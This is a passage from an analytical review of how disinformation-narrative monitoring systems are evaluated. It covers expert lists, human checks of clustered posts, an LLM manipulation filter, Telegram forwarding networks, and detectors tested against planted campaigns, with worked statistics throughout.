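On PolyNarrative, the graph method had a lower acceptance rate than clustering but more accepted labels, because it produced more labels overall. An average annotator accepted about 186 graph labels and rejected 206, compared with 137 accepted and 94 rejected for clustering. The graph method therefore had about 49 more accepted labels and 112 more rejected ones.

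The test found a gap in an expert list. Both annotators accepted the label "Market-driven energy production is superior to government regulation and restrictive environmental mandates", which the graph system had drawn from 99 advertisements, but none of the seven listed narratives mentions regulation or markets. Five other accepted labels contained related arguments, and Upravitelev and colleagues propose a new category for all six.

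But the standard for accepting a label was low. Under the guidelines, annotators judged whether a label could work as disinformation, and it didn't have to be false. Both annotators accepted one saying that a proposed oil tax increase is harmful and should be defeated. That is an ordinary political position, so an alert about it would be a false alarm at the narrative level.

Acceptance also didn't filter out groups that mixed opposing views. Among the unlisted PolyNarrative labels that both annotators accepted, the one drawn from the most articles (328) refers only to "conflicting perspectives" on whether climate change is real, what causes it and whether anyone can control it, which isn't a position anyone campaigns for. It seems to describe a group containing both deniers and their opponents, but the annotators couldn't check because they saw only the label.

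The two annotators agreed fairly well on which labels were disinformation narratives. Both accepted 68% to 74% of the labels that at least one of them accepted. They agreed much less on which labels were new. At least one annotator placed 53 of PolyNarrative's graph labels outside the collection's subjects, but both did so for only 14. Among the clustered labels from the advertisements, at least one annotator considered 37 on subject but unlisted, and both did so for only 2. Even a label that both called unlisted may match a listed narrative, since they saw only the four nearest entries and EU DisinfoTest alone has 170.

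Both annotators co-authored the study and had backgrounds in language technology. Knowing the project may have made them more willing to accept its output, and neither specialized in energy policy or the war. Upravitelev and colleagues call the exercise a pilot and want a larger, independent panel before anyone adds a label to an expert list. The 47% to 62% is best taken as a rough estimate of the share of labels that seem worth reviewing further.

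### Language models as judges

If language models could do this reading, tests would be much cheaper. Upravitelev and colleagues gave the same task to two mid-sized open models, Gemma and Qwen. They ran each model in the four roles used for extraction, for a total of eight judges.

The models' agreement with the human annotators on whether a label was a disinformation narrative was between 0.53 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance. The two annotators' agreement with each other was similar, at 0.50 to 0.58, but the models were scored only on the clearer cases because their comparison left out every label on which the annotators disagreed.

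The two models' agreement with each other was 0.76 to 0.83, far higher than their agreement with people. Checking one model's verdicts against another's would give false reassurance, because the models share tendencies that the annotators don't, such as accepting more labels. Gemma accepted more labels than either annotator in all four runs, by 4 to 28 percentage points. It may have done so because it had also written the labels, but Qwen accepted more than both annotators on PolyNarrative too.

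The models did worst on new narratives, where help would be most valuable. Even when one vote from any of the eight judges was enough, they found at most 26% of the labels that at least one person had placed outside the collection's subjects. When all eight judges agreed that a label was on subject but unlisted, people had said the same in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the run. But unanimous votes were rare, and on PolyNarrative's graph labels they picked up only 12 of the 76 that an annotator had flagged. A team could use unanimous votes to decide what to read first, but would miss most of the candidates if it read only those labels.

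## Human checks of output from real streams

No list exists of the narratives in a live stream, so researchers testing a monitoring system on live data usually ask people to read its output. These readers can judge whether a label makes sense or whether a post belongs in its cluster. They rarely see the posts that the system discarded, so their judgments are much better evidence about false alarms than about misses. They also judge mostly the wording of posts, which can't establish that the posters were working together.

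### One day of Ukrainian posts

Vykhopen and colleagues compared their company's daily HDBSCAN run with two streaming methods, DenStream and DBSTREAM, which both started from six days of earlier documents. All three methods used the same encoder, language model and prompt. The company's Ukrainian sources yield about 17,000 documents a day before cleaning, and the team clustered 11,466 on the test day. Both streaming methods summarise posts in micro-clusters, but DBSTREAM joins neighbouring micro-clusters according to how densely posts fill the space between them.

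Two standard scores then measured how compact and well separated the clusters were. The silhouette score compares each post's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the average distance from post *i* to the rest of its cluster, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the average distance to the posts of the nearest other cluster. The score for a whole clustering is the average over all posts. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

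In the earlier example, HDBSCAN sorted eight posts on a line into a cluster of four about theft and a cluster of three about a power cut, leaving one post about a lost dog unclustered. Post E, at position 10, has an average distance of 3 from the other power-cut posts and 8.5 from the theft posts, so its score is (8.5 − 3)/8.5, or 0.65. The average score for the seven clustered posts is 0.80.

The Davies-Bouldin index compares whole clusters:

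$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

*S*<sub>i</sub> is the average distance from the posts in cluster *i* to its centre, *M*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between the centres of clusters *i* and *j*, and *k* is the number of clusters. Each cluster's value comes from the neighbour it is hardest to tell apart from. Lower values are better, and the minimum is 0. In the example, the theft posts are on average 1 from their centre, the power-cut posts are 1.33 from theirs, and the centres are 10.5 apart, so the value is (1 + 1.33)/10.5, or about 0.22.

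On the Ukrainian documents, DenStream had the best scores and the shortest total run time:

| Method | Silhouette (higher is better) | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) | Clusters | Narrative candidates | Training, seconds | Prediction, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 0.592 | 0.550 | 1,063 | 118 | 13 | 1.3 |
| DBSTREAM | 0.327 | 1.220 | 266 | 58 | 232 | 127 |
| DenStream | 0.685 | 0.453 | 303 | 53 | 3.56 | 1.7 |

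The time DenStream saves hardly matters at this volume, because HDBSCAN takes only about 14 seconds to process a day's documents. The practical reasons to use DenStream are to save memory and to handle much larger streams. Run times also depend on the software. Vykhopen and colleagues found that River, a popular library, could miscalculate the centres of DenStream's micro-clusters, so they switched to another implementation.

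Discarding posts that don't fit well in any cluster is an easy way to improve the quality scores. If the lost-dog post joins the power-cut cluster instead of becoming noise, the silhouette score in the example drops from 0.80 to 0.58 and the Davies-Bouldin index rises from 0.22 to 0.52. Vykhopen and colleagues don't report how many documents each method left out, so some of DenStream's lead could come from discarding more of them. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* removes incoherent clusters before scoring, but it reports how many remain.

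Both scores depend on what the posts say only through their embeddings. Posts from thirty people accusing the flood charity and thirty defending it could form one tight, isolated cluster with an excellent score.

Vykhopen and colleagues also used measures designed for narratives, and HDBSCAN did better on them. It scored 0.352 on distinctness, which measures how far each narrative's centre lies from the others, while DenStream scored 0.319, although they say in their discussion that DenStream was superior on this measure. HDBSCAN's clusters were also less spread out around their centres, at 0.286 against 0.319. The comparison may be slightly unfair to DenStream because the company had tuned its labelling step on HDBSCAN's clusters.

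### Is 84% better than 78%?

Annotators then judged the narratives themselves. They accepted 89 of 106 from DenStream (84.0%), 94 of 116 from DBSTREAM (81.0%) and 183 of 236 from HDBSCAN (77.5%).

A gap of six points can easily arise by chance in samples of this size. The usual test divides the gap by its expected random variation. DenStream and HDBSCAN together had an acceptance rate of 0.795, which gives

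$$z = \frac{0.840 - 0.775}{\sqrt{0.795 \times 0.205 \times \left(\frac{1}{106} + \frac{1}{236}\right)}} \approx 1.36$$

The conventional 5% level requires a *z* of at least 1.96. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 17% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a 2-point advantage for HDBSCAN to a 15-point advantage for DenStream.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the judgements as independent. The numbers judged (106, 116 and 236) are exactly twice the numbers of narrative candidates (53, 58 and 118), and Vykhopen and colleagues don't explain why. The most likely reason is that two annotators each judged every candidate. Two people reading the same sentence often agree, so 106 judgements of 53 narratives carry less information than judgements of 106 different ones. If the two annotators always agreed,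 *z* would be only 0.96. The language model may instead have written two narratives for each cluster, but those wouldn't be independent either.

A study would need roughly 590 independent judgements per method to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of this size. At its test-day rate, DenStream would take 11 days to produce that many candidates.

HDBSCAN and DenStream differ far more in the number of accepted narratives than in the acceptance rate. If there were two annotators, each accepted on average about 92 of HDBSCAN's candidates and 45 of DenStream's. Switching to DenStream would give the analyst 65 fewer candidates to review but also about 47 fewer acceptable ones, so HDBSCAN is the better choice for an analyst worried about missing a campaign.

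It would be a better one if many of the 47 were duplicates. HDBSCAN may split one narrative across several clusters, and annotators could reasonably accept each piece. The comparison doesn't include a count of the different narratives among the accepted labels. HDBSCAN's higher distinctness score is a small reason to doubt that duplicates explain the whole difference.

The acceptance rates also leave out every cluster that the language model classed as something other than a narrative, 945 for HDBSCAN and 250 for DenStream. If 5% of the 945 did contain a narrative, the system missed 47, about half as many as it found. Reading a random sample of 100 rejected clusters would have given a rough estimate of the actual percentage.

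Vykhopen and colleagues are also unclear about which encoder produced their embeddings. They describe a multilingual MiniLM model, but their footnote names all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was trained mainly on English. One multilingual MiniLM model is called paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2. The footnote may be a mistake, but if it is correct, the system sorted Ukrainian and Russian texts with an encoder poorly suited to either language, and probably relied heavily on shared names and spellings. This would affect all three clustering methods, so their ranking might still hold, but the results would be weak evidence of how well a system with a suitable encoder works.

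The test also covers a single day. Vykhopen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study slow shifts in the news or rare shocks, the conditions in which a streaming method should differ most from one that restarts daily.

### Checking the edges of clusters

Checking individual posts can reveal that a cluster with a good label is mixed. Farr and colleagues ran such a check on the discussion of Nicolás Maduro's capture, using 9,914 posts by 3,799 users on X between 2 and 7 January 2026. Their system clustered posts in twelve-hour windows, with a new window starting every four hours.

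The check covered up to five posts from each of three parts of every cluster, namely the quarter nearest the centre, the middle half and the outermost quarter. Of the 1,033 posts sampled from 85 clusters, 91% were in an appropriate cluster. This design is much stronger than checking only central posts, because stray posts tend to lie at the edge. The results confirmed that posts further from the centre were less likely to fit. An analyst's display could therefore mark distant posts as doubtful.

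The 91% applies only to posts that ended up in a cluster. In an average window, 49% of posts were noise, so of every 100 collected, roughly 46 were in an appropriate cluster, 5 were in a wrong one, and 49 were not checked. Posts also had to match only their cluster's main theme, which is easier than matching a narrative, since posts welcoming the capture and posts calling it a kidnapping could share a theme.

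Farr and colleagues followed 37 narratives, half of which lasted no more than two windows. Because neighbouring windows share eight hours of posts, a narrative can last two windows without any new posts. The longest-lived narrative, which lasted 88 hours, was mainstream reporting of the American operation. A rule that treated persistence as a sign of a campaign would have ranked this ordinary news as the most likely campaign.

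Their figures for how far narratives drifted may mislead if read as cosine distances. The system links clusters from successive windows only when the cosine similarity of their centres exceeds 0.85, so the cosine distance between linked centres must be below 0.15. Yet the reported median is 0.32, and a tenth of the links exceed 0.50. These figures would fit if they were straight-line distances between embeddings scaled to length 1, because a similarity of 0.85 then corresponds to a distance of 0.55. In that case, the median cosine distance is only about 0.05, and the narratives changed much less than the reported figures suggest.

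### A filter that looks for manipulation

Both of those systems cluster ordinary and manipulative posts together. Schneider and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of post before clustering by having a language model read each one. They collected 1,255,895 posts about German politicians from the weeks around the February 2025 federal election.

The filtering prompt describes motifs from documented campaigns, such as betrayal by elites or a threat to national identity that makes the nation's people victims. It also includes examples of legitimate criticism so that the model can distinguish the two. The model labels each post, gives a reason, and passes on only the posts it labels as fragments of a manipulative narrative.

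The filter can also use knowledge that embeddings of the wording would miss. In one case the model recognised the web address rtde.media as a stand-in for the Russian state outlet RT, although the prompt didn't mention it. This is useful evidence about a post's source, but it depends on the model having learned about the address in training, and a new campaign can register a different address.

The clustering does not depend on predefined categories, which Schneider and colleagues present as a key advantage of the system, but the filter looks for motifs they chose. A campaign with an unfamiliar motif may never reach the clustering step. The labels also resemble the prompt. Many begin with phrases such as "State Betrayal" or "Deliberate Sabotage", and it is hard to know how much of this language comes from the posts and how much from the instructions, given at several stages, to look for hidden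 motives.

The clustering produced 41 narratives. In the largest, 15,379 posts accuse the government of deliberately endangering German children by admitting violent migrants. The next two are about a proxy war against Russia (10,450 posts) and dangerous vaccines (9,354 posts). Schneider and colleagues sorted the 41 by hand into four broad themes: population replacement, US control of Germany, a climate dictatorship, and the right-wing party AfD as the country's saviour.

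Some labels combine a conspiracy theory with ordinary electioneering. One includes both the claim that the Green politician Robert Habeck is destroying the economy on purpose and the claim that he is doing so through incompetence. Many voters could sincerely believe he is incompetent without believing in a plot, and the cluster may well contain posts from both these voters and people who believe in the plot.

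The number 41 depends on the minimum cluster size:

| Minimum cluster size | Clusters | Share left as noise | Average distance between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 118 | 43.80% | 0.323 |
| 200 | 75 | 40.04% | 0.315 |
| 400 | 41 | 29.73% | 0.306 |
| 600 | 32 | 30.16% | 0.305 |
| 800 | 29 | 31.17% | 0.295 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 32.19% | 0.286 |

Schneider and colleagues chose 400 because it left the least noise while keeping the labels reasonably distinct. Neither criterion involves checking the clusters against the posts. Raising the value from 100 to 400 reduces noise because the software keeps more large, general groups whole, including posts that had fallen between the smaller groups inside them. An analyst looking for a small campaign could find the 118 clusters more useful despite the extra noise.

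### What the filter missed

A human rater judged 100 posts that the filter had flagged and 100 that it had not, in random order and without seeing the model's verdicts:

| | Manipulative, according to the rater | Not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The reported recall of 0.92 holds only for this balanced sample. If the filter flagged a tenth of the whole stream, it missed about 68,000 manipulative posts, and its recall was about 55%.

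The cluster sizes can be used to check the flagged share. The five largest clusters contain 42,165 posts. Each of the other 36 has between 400 posts, the minimum, and 3,266, the size of the fifth largest. The 41 clusters therefore contain between about 57,000 and 160,000 posts in total. Since 29.73% of the flagged posts were classed as noise, the filter must have flagged between 80,000 and 227,000 posts, or 6% to 18% of the stream. Recall would be about 43% at the lower end of that range and 71% at the upper end.

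The small sample also adds uncertainty. Finding six manipulative posts among 100 is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 13%. With a tenth of the stream flagged, that range implies recall between 37% and 77%. The reported 92% could be right only if the sample was, by chance, very unrepresentative.

The rater could also mark a post as borderline, and Schneider and colleagues replaced such posts until they had 200 clear ones. This makes the test easier than the real task, where the filter must also classify ambiguous posts. Because the study had only one rater, we also can't know how often a second would have disagreed.

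In a second round, the rater saw the model's verdict and explanation for each of the 200 posts and agreed with the logic for 191 of them (95.5%). The rater's own verdict had differed from the model's on 40 posts, so the rater must have found the model's explanation logical for at least 31 of those. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling a campaign fragment from a sincere populist opinion. The result is also a reason for care in presenting alerts, because an analyst who reads the model's explanation before the post may find it persuasive even when the flag is wrong.

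### Do the false alarms turn into noise?

Schneider and colleagues expect HDBSCAN to discard most wrongly flagged posts as noise, because such posts are scattered while the fragments of a campaign resemble one another.

This is plausible for a one-off complaint about a pothole that happens to mention corrupt elites, but much less so for their own example of a voter who would support a party only if its programme included "#Remigration". The Hungarian think tank Republikon describes remigration, which in practice would mean the mass expulsion of people from migrant backgrounds, as one of the AfD's main slogans. During an election, many supporters will post a party's slogan because they agree with it. Their posts share a subject and a demand, and often a hashtag, so they are likely to form the kind of dense group that HDBSCAN keeps.

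The reported numbers also limit how much noise could help. Of every 100 flagged posts, about 34 are false positives and about 30 become noise. The effect on precision depends on which posts those 30 are:

| Which flagged posts become noise | Precision among the clustered posts | Manipulative posts lost as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only false positives | 94% | 0% |
| False positives twice as often as manipulative posts | 73% | 22% |
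| Both kinds equally often | 66% | 30% |

Even in the best case, the clusters contain some false positives, though their true share could be somewhat lower than 34% because the sample is small. If slogans and other shared opinions are denser than the manipulative posts, precision would fall below 66%.

A direct test would take little work. The same rater could judge 100 posts from the clusters and 100 from the noise, without knowing which were which. If Schneider and colleagues are right, nearly all the false positives will be in the noise. Their published audit covers only the filter, so there is no separate precision figure for the 41 clusters.

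### Following messages between Telegram channels

Tracking who shares which messages can come closer to detecting coordination than clustering alone. Vistak and colleagues collected 1,352,668 messages from 98 Telegram channels. They began with channels that Ukrainian fact-checkers had identified as unreliable or suspicious, then added popular Ukrainian news channels. They analysed the 81,369 messages (6% of the total) that had forwarding links or near-copies in other channels. They therefore missed any narrative that one channel repeated in its own words and nobody forwarded or copied.

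Three annotators labelled 412 messages using the list of pro-Russian narratives described earlier. They agreed closely on whether a message contained a narrative (0.887, where 0 is chance-level agreement) and less closely on which narrative it was (0.626).

Embeddings did badly at the same task. Vistak and colleagues compared each message with the listed narratives and assigned the nearest one if it was similar enough. On the 103 messages that all three annotators labelled, they scored each method's yes-or-no answers with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Three encoders scored between 0.37 and 0.51. Their correlation with the annotators' answers ranged from −0.07 to 0.14, hardly better than guessing. Multilingual MiniLM did best of the three on both measures. Matching was difficult because messages often implied a narrative without using any of its language.

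A language model given labelled examples with explanations scored 0.85 on these messages and 0.82 on all 412. This is a large improvement, so a system that needs to recognise known narratives should probably have a language model read the posts.

Despite this score, the model could still make errors that would matter to an analyst. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should assign no narrative to general news. But one of the prompt's own examples is a news report that the politician Vitali Klitschko wants to lower the conscription age. It is labelled as discrediting the Ukrainian authorities because it could frighten people and damage his reputation. A model that learns from this example will flag a lot of accurate reporting.

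Some of the published output fits that worry. The system applied the label "Ukraine is an instrument of the United States" to a report, credited to the *Wall Street Journal*, about American limits on long-range missiles. In another post, the writer repeats an Odesa resident's remark that Ukraine is an artificial country and asks what is going on in such people's heads. The writer is evidently appalled, but the system recorded the post as supporting the narrative. Vistak and colleagues chose these messages to illustrate links between channels, so the messages can't be used to estimate an error rate.

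The model assigned a narrative to 29,649 of the 81,369 messages (36%). The researchers called a channel "narrative-active" if it had at least 50 labelled messages and at least 60% of them carried a narrative, and 41 channels qualified. A channel that reports a lot of war news can qualify if the model mistakes that news for propaganda.

To find copies without a forwarding tag (hidden forwards), the researchers linked messages from different channels whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.985. This found 76% of 3,215 known hidden forwards. The figure is one of the few measurements of recall on a real stream, and it shows that copying is fairly easy to detect. This result doesn't apply to a campaign whose accounts each tell the story in their own way, since few such posts would be similar enough to be linked.

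Only 121 of 34,967 forwards crossed between the narrative-active channels and the rest. Near-copies crossed more often, 1,078 times out of 52,414. Of those, 822 went from other channels to narrative-active ones and 256 went the other way, which is the opposite of what one would expect if narrative-active channels were feeding propaganda to ordinary news channels. Many of these near-copies may be news that one channel took from another, or that both took from the same agency at different speeds.

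Vistak and colleagues put more weight on indirect routes. About 54% of the possible pairs with one channel from each group are connected by at most three steps of near-copying, compared with 2% by up to four steps of forwarding. They take this to suggest that narratives often pass between the groups through intermediaries. However, the steps in a route need not involve the same message. If one channel copies a weather report from a second, and the second has copied a casualty figure from a third, the first and third count as connected even though no narrative travelled between them.

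The forwarding data help an analyst identify prominent sources. The channel rian_ru accounts for 612 of the 3,016 forwards that began in narrative-active channels. Seventeen other channels forwarded its posts, and it forwarded nothing from the collection. But people also forward a news channel because they find it useful, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the 17 channels had an arrangement with it.

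Combining several signals doesn't establish whether channels are coordinated either. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) scored six Telegram channels on similarity of meaning between messages, variety of vocabulary, phrasing shared with other channels and burstiness of posting. Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, had very similar messages but came last on the combined score in every period. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to its use of Russian, which gives it a varied vocabulary and almost no phrases in common with English-language channels. Its low score therefore reflects its language at least as much as its behaviour. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian news aggregator, came first in four of the six periods because of its repetitive wording and sudden bursts of posts, but any channel that relays breaking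 news in short, formulaic messages would show much the same pattern.

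## Tests with campaigns planted in a stream

Researchers can write a campaign themselves, add its posts to a copy of a real stream, and count how many of the planted accounts a detector finds. Because they know every account in the campaign, they can measure recall exactly, which neither expert lists nor human checks allow.

Real streams almost never come with such a list. Telegram publishes no takedown data, and finding campaigns on other platforms depends heavily on luck. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reported that most researchers find networks of automated accounts through random encounters or outside tips. A platform's own records can also split one campaign across several data sets. A blog post from the German research institute GESIS, *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, describes an Iranian campaign that Twitter released as five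 separate data sets, although accounts in different sets had posted the same messages. A detector that linked accounts across the five sets would have been right, but a test against any one set would have counted those links as false alarms.

In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues blame the lack of common test data on platforms' data-sharing rules. They propose building artificial campaigns from pieces of original ones.

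### Twenty campaigns on Telegram

For TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns among the messages they had collected from 195 Telegram channels. Each planted channel copied the title, description and style of a real one. A language model gave the planted channel plausible cover by writing ten ordinary posts a day in reaction to that day's headlines. In most tests, the channel also published four posts a day pushing the campaign's narrative.

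All the narratives were fictional, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis posted none of the campaign text to Telegram. Some narratives named invented organisations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys, similar to the rumour in the flooded town. Others were vague, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The 20 configurations differed in the number of channels (5, 10 or 20), the wording, the languages, the timing, the use of links and how often the channels pushed the narrative. Most ran in two calm weeks of July 2025, and three ran in the first two weeks of the war between Iran and Israel. Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated every campaign three times with new text and averaged the results.

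They then tried five families of detectors, which look for channels that share identical text, links, posting times, wording or meaning. A detector counts the matching pairs of messages between channels *i* and *j*, written *c*<sub>ij</sub>, and divides by the channels' activity:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\, n_j}}$$

Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of original posts from channel *i*. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. The division is necessary because two busy channels that cover the same war will publish many similar posts. In early tests without the division, large organic channels ranked above the campaign.

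### What ROC-AUC measures

Antonakaki and Ioannidis summarise each detector with the ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of campaign channels flagged against the share of organic channels flagged as the detector's threshold is lowered from a level at which it flags nothing. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen organic one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

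Suppose two campaign channels score 0.9 and 0.4, and three organic channels score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a campaign channel with an organic one. The campaign channel scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUC doesn't depend on how rare campaigns are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But a detector with a high AUC can still produce a list of suspects that is mostly wrong.

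### Surface traces and shared meaning

The table shows each detector's AUC on the real data. The middle column covers campaigns that leave the trace the detector looks for, and the last column covers the rest.

| What links two channels | AUC if the campaign leaves this trace | AUC otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
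| Posts in the same two-minute slots | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Nearly the same words within six hours | 1.00 | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 (four narrative posts a day) | 0.87 to 0.94 (one a day) |

Some campaigns produce identical text, shared links and synchronized posts as by-products, but a campaign can exist without them. Researchers used to have a good reason to rely on these signs anyway. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argued that such patterns are "difficult to camouflage" because people hired to pose as ordinary citizens have little motivation to vary what they post. This argument is much weaker now that a language model can write the posts.

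Some values in the last column are well below 0.5, so the detector ranked organic channels above the campaign. This is probably because real news channels often carry the same agency text, while these planted channels did not. An analyst who relied on identical text would therefore flag news aggregators.

Matching by meaning found every campaign that posted four narrative messages per channel per day, whether its channels wrote in one language or two and whether there were five or twenty of them. The war also had little effect. In the worst of these cases, 87% of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the ten-channel campaign.

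The TeleTwin detector compares posts with other posts that restate the same claim, which is much easier than matching messages to abstract statements of narratives, the task in Vistak and colleagues' Telegram study. This difference would explain why embeddings from the same type of encoder were hardly better than guessing in that study but achieved a perfect AUC here. None of the 20 configurations tested a campaign whose members support a narrative with unrelated anecdotes, so the perfect AUC is little evidence that the detector would find one.

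The planted campaigns may also have been easier to find than real ones because one model wrote all their cover posts from the same day's headlines, which could have made the channels resemble one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that the covers may be less varied than real ones. The effect can't have been very large, though, because channels with the same kind of cover but fewer narrative posts were much harder to find.

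The test also left out the clustering step of a narrative monitoring system. DiNaM's minimum cluster size is 25 posts. Ten channels that each push a narrative four times a day produce 40 posts, enough for a daily cluster, but at one post a day each they produce only 10.

### Quiet campaigns

In two configurations, ten channels each published one narrative post a day. Matching by meaning had an AUC of 0.94 when the channels paraphrased the same message and 0.87 when each restated the claim in its own borrowed voice. Despite these fairly high AUCs, only 10% of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign in the first case, and 3% in the second. The 3% represents one campaign channel in 30 places, counted over the three versions of the second campaign.

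The gap follows from the AUC. With 10 campaign channels and 195 organic ones, there are 1,950 pairs of one campaign channel and one organic channel. An AUC of 0.94 means that the organic channel ranks higher in about 117 of these pairs, so the average campaign channel has about 12 organic channels above it. At an AUC of 0.87, it has about 25. An analyst who has time for only the top ten channels will usually miss the campaign.

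The scoring formula shows why the frequency of narrative posts matters. Suppose each narrative post matches one post in every other campaign channel, and the cover posts match nothing. If four of a channel's 14 daily posts carry the narrative, each tie is 4/14, and five ties add up to 1.43. If only one of 11 does, the five ties add up to 0.45. In a week of real data with no campaign in it, the median organic channel scored 0.14, and a tenth of the channels scored above 0.44. A channel posting the narrative four times a day would therefore score well above nearly all organic channels, while one posting it once a day would score about the same as the organic channels that are most alike.

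Both quiet campaigns also used vague narratives, but the vagueness was not what made them hard to detect, because the same kinds of narrative gave an AUC of 1.00 at four posts a day. In the harder of the two cases, matching by meaning lost its advantage over matching by wording, and both methods had an AUC of 0.87.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set the threshold for each campaign at the point where the detector finds 80% of its channels, and counted the organic channels above it:

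| Campaign | Campaign channels found | Organic channels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four narrative posts a day | 8 of 10 | At most 0.3%, or fewer than 1 of 195 | At least 93% |
| One a day, each channel in its own voice | 8 of 10 | 16.6%, or about 32 of 195 | About 20% |

In the second case, the analyst has 40 channels to examine, and 8 of them belong to the campaign. That precision could be acceptable to a research team with a few days to spare, but a public list of "coordinated channels" with the same precision would wrongly include four channels out of every five.

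An analyst also wouldn't know where to put the threshold. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could find the threshold that catches 80% because they knew the members. On a live stream, a team could plant a few campaigns to choose a threshold, but it would only suit real campaigns that resemble the planted ones.

Planting a campaign gives an exact count of the planted channels that a detector misses, but the count of false alarms is less certain. The test treats all 195 real channels as organic, although nobody knows whether some were acting by arrangement. They include 14 Russian and four Iranian state outlets or official channels, and some of these could plausibly have taken instructions from the same office. Some of the 32 flags could therefore be correct.

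### Whose channels the detector flags

The false flags for the quiet campaign fell very unevenly. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had labelled each channel's political perspective from its description and a sample of posts:

| Perspective | Organic channels wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Open-source intelligence aggregators | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran and its allies | 27% |
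| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

These are averages over the three versions of the campaign in which each channel used its own voice. Most of the groups at the top have members that relay the same sources. Aggregators collect the same footage and reports, and state-aligned outlets repeat one another. A detector based on similarity will flag such channels whether or not anyone coordinated their posts.

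Percentages also don't show how many channels are involved. Of the 100 channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis later simulated, 51 were pro-Russian and 15 belonged to alternative geopolitics. At the rates above, the detector would flag about 8 of the 51 and 4 or 5 of the 15, so pro-Russian channels could make up the largest group on the analyst's list despite their lower rate.

The method falsely flagged none of the Israeli channels, the lowest rate of any group, but there were only eight of them. Even if the true rate were 31%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no false flags among eight independent channels. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis instead matched posts by wording during the war, the detector falsely flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), 56% of the aggregators and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab channels.

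The Israeli group was small partly because the large Israeli news outlets publish on Telegram in Hebrew, which the collection leaves out. Adding the missing languages could change the size of the groups and how alike their posts are.

If an agency investigates 40 flagged channels and most of the innocent ones share a political outlook, it ends up monitoring that community more closely than others, and any real violations it finds there will seem to confirm that the detector works. This problem would not be visible in an overall false positive rate of 16.6%. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend auditing errors by community and warn against using the detectors without human review.

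### A simulated background

In the second part of TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real channels with simulated ones. A language model simulated each of 100 channels, hour by hour. For each channel, the model received the title, description and eight past posts, along with up to 12 recent messages from other channels that channel tended to forward. It then wrote new posts or forwarded old ones. The researchers replayed the real messages of 20 official and state channels so that news could enter the simulation.

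The simulation was realistic in some respects. Nobody told the simulated channels that a war had begun, yet their daily number of messages about the region's conflicts correlated with the real number at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two statistical baselines. But volume rose only 2.2-fold on the first day of the war, compared with 10.6-fold in reality, and about half of the simulated messages were about the conflicts, compared with about a quarter of the real ones.

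Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added ten campaign channels that each published four narrative posts a day. Matching by meaning had found such campaigns perfectly in the real data, but in the simulation its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, close to guessing. No other detector exceeded 0.63 on any paraphrased campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, matching by meaning also had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 organic channels, which gives a precision of 10% to 11%. Picking channels at random would give about 8%.

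The simulated channels were so alike that their ordinary posting looked like a campaign. With no campaign present, their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. A score of 6.1 is an average of 1.2 for each of a channel's five strongest ties. Between two equally active channels, 1.2 means more than one matching pair of messages for every message either one published. For the median real channel, the figure is about one pair for every 36 messages. The simulated channels were alike because they all reacted to the same official news in the style of the same model.

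The simulated campaign channels were also harder to find because they published an average of 45.5 cover posts a day, compared with 10 in the real-data test. By the same arithmetic as before, four narrative posts among 49.5 give a score of about 0.40, slightly below the quiet campaign's. These campaigns would probably have been hard to find from a top-ten list even against a real background. Antonakaki and Ioannidis mention both differences and think the similar background had the much larger effect. They are probably right about the AUC, since the quiet campaigns in real data still reached 0.87 or more, but confirming this would require a test that changed one thing at a time.

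### What this means for platforms full of AI text

Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that campaigns may become harder to detect as people write more of their ordinary posts with language models. This is plausible because matching by meaning depends on organic channels being varied, and posts will vary less when thousands of people ask a few models to comment on the same headline than when they write alone.

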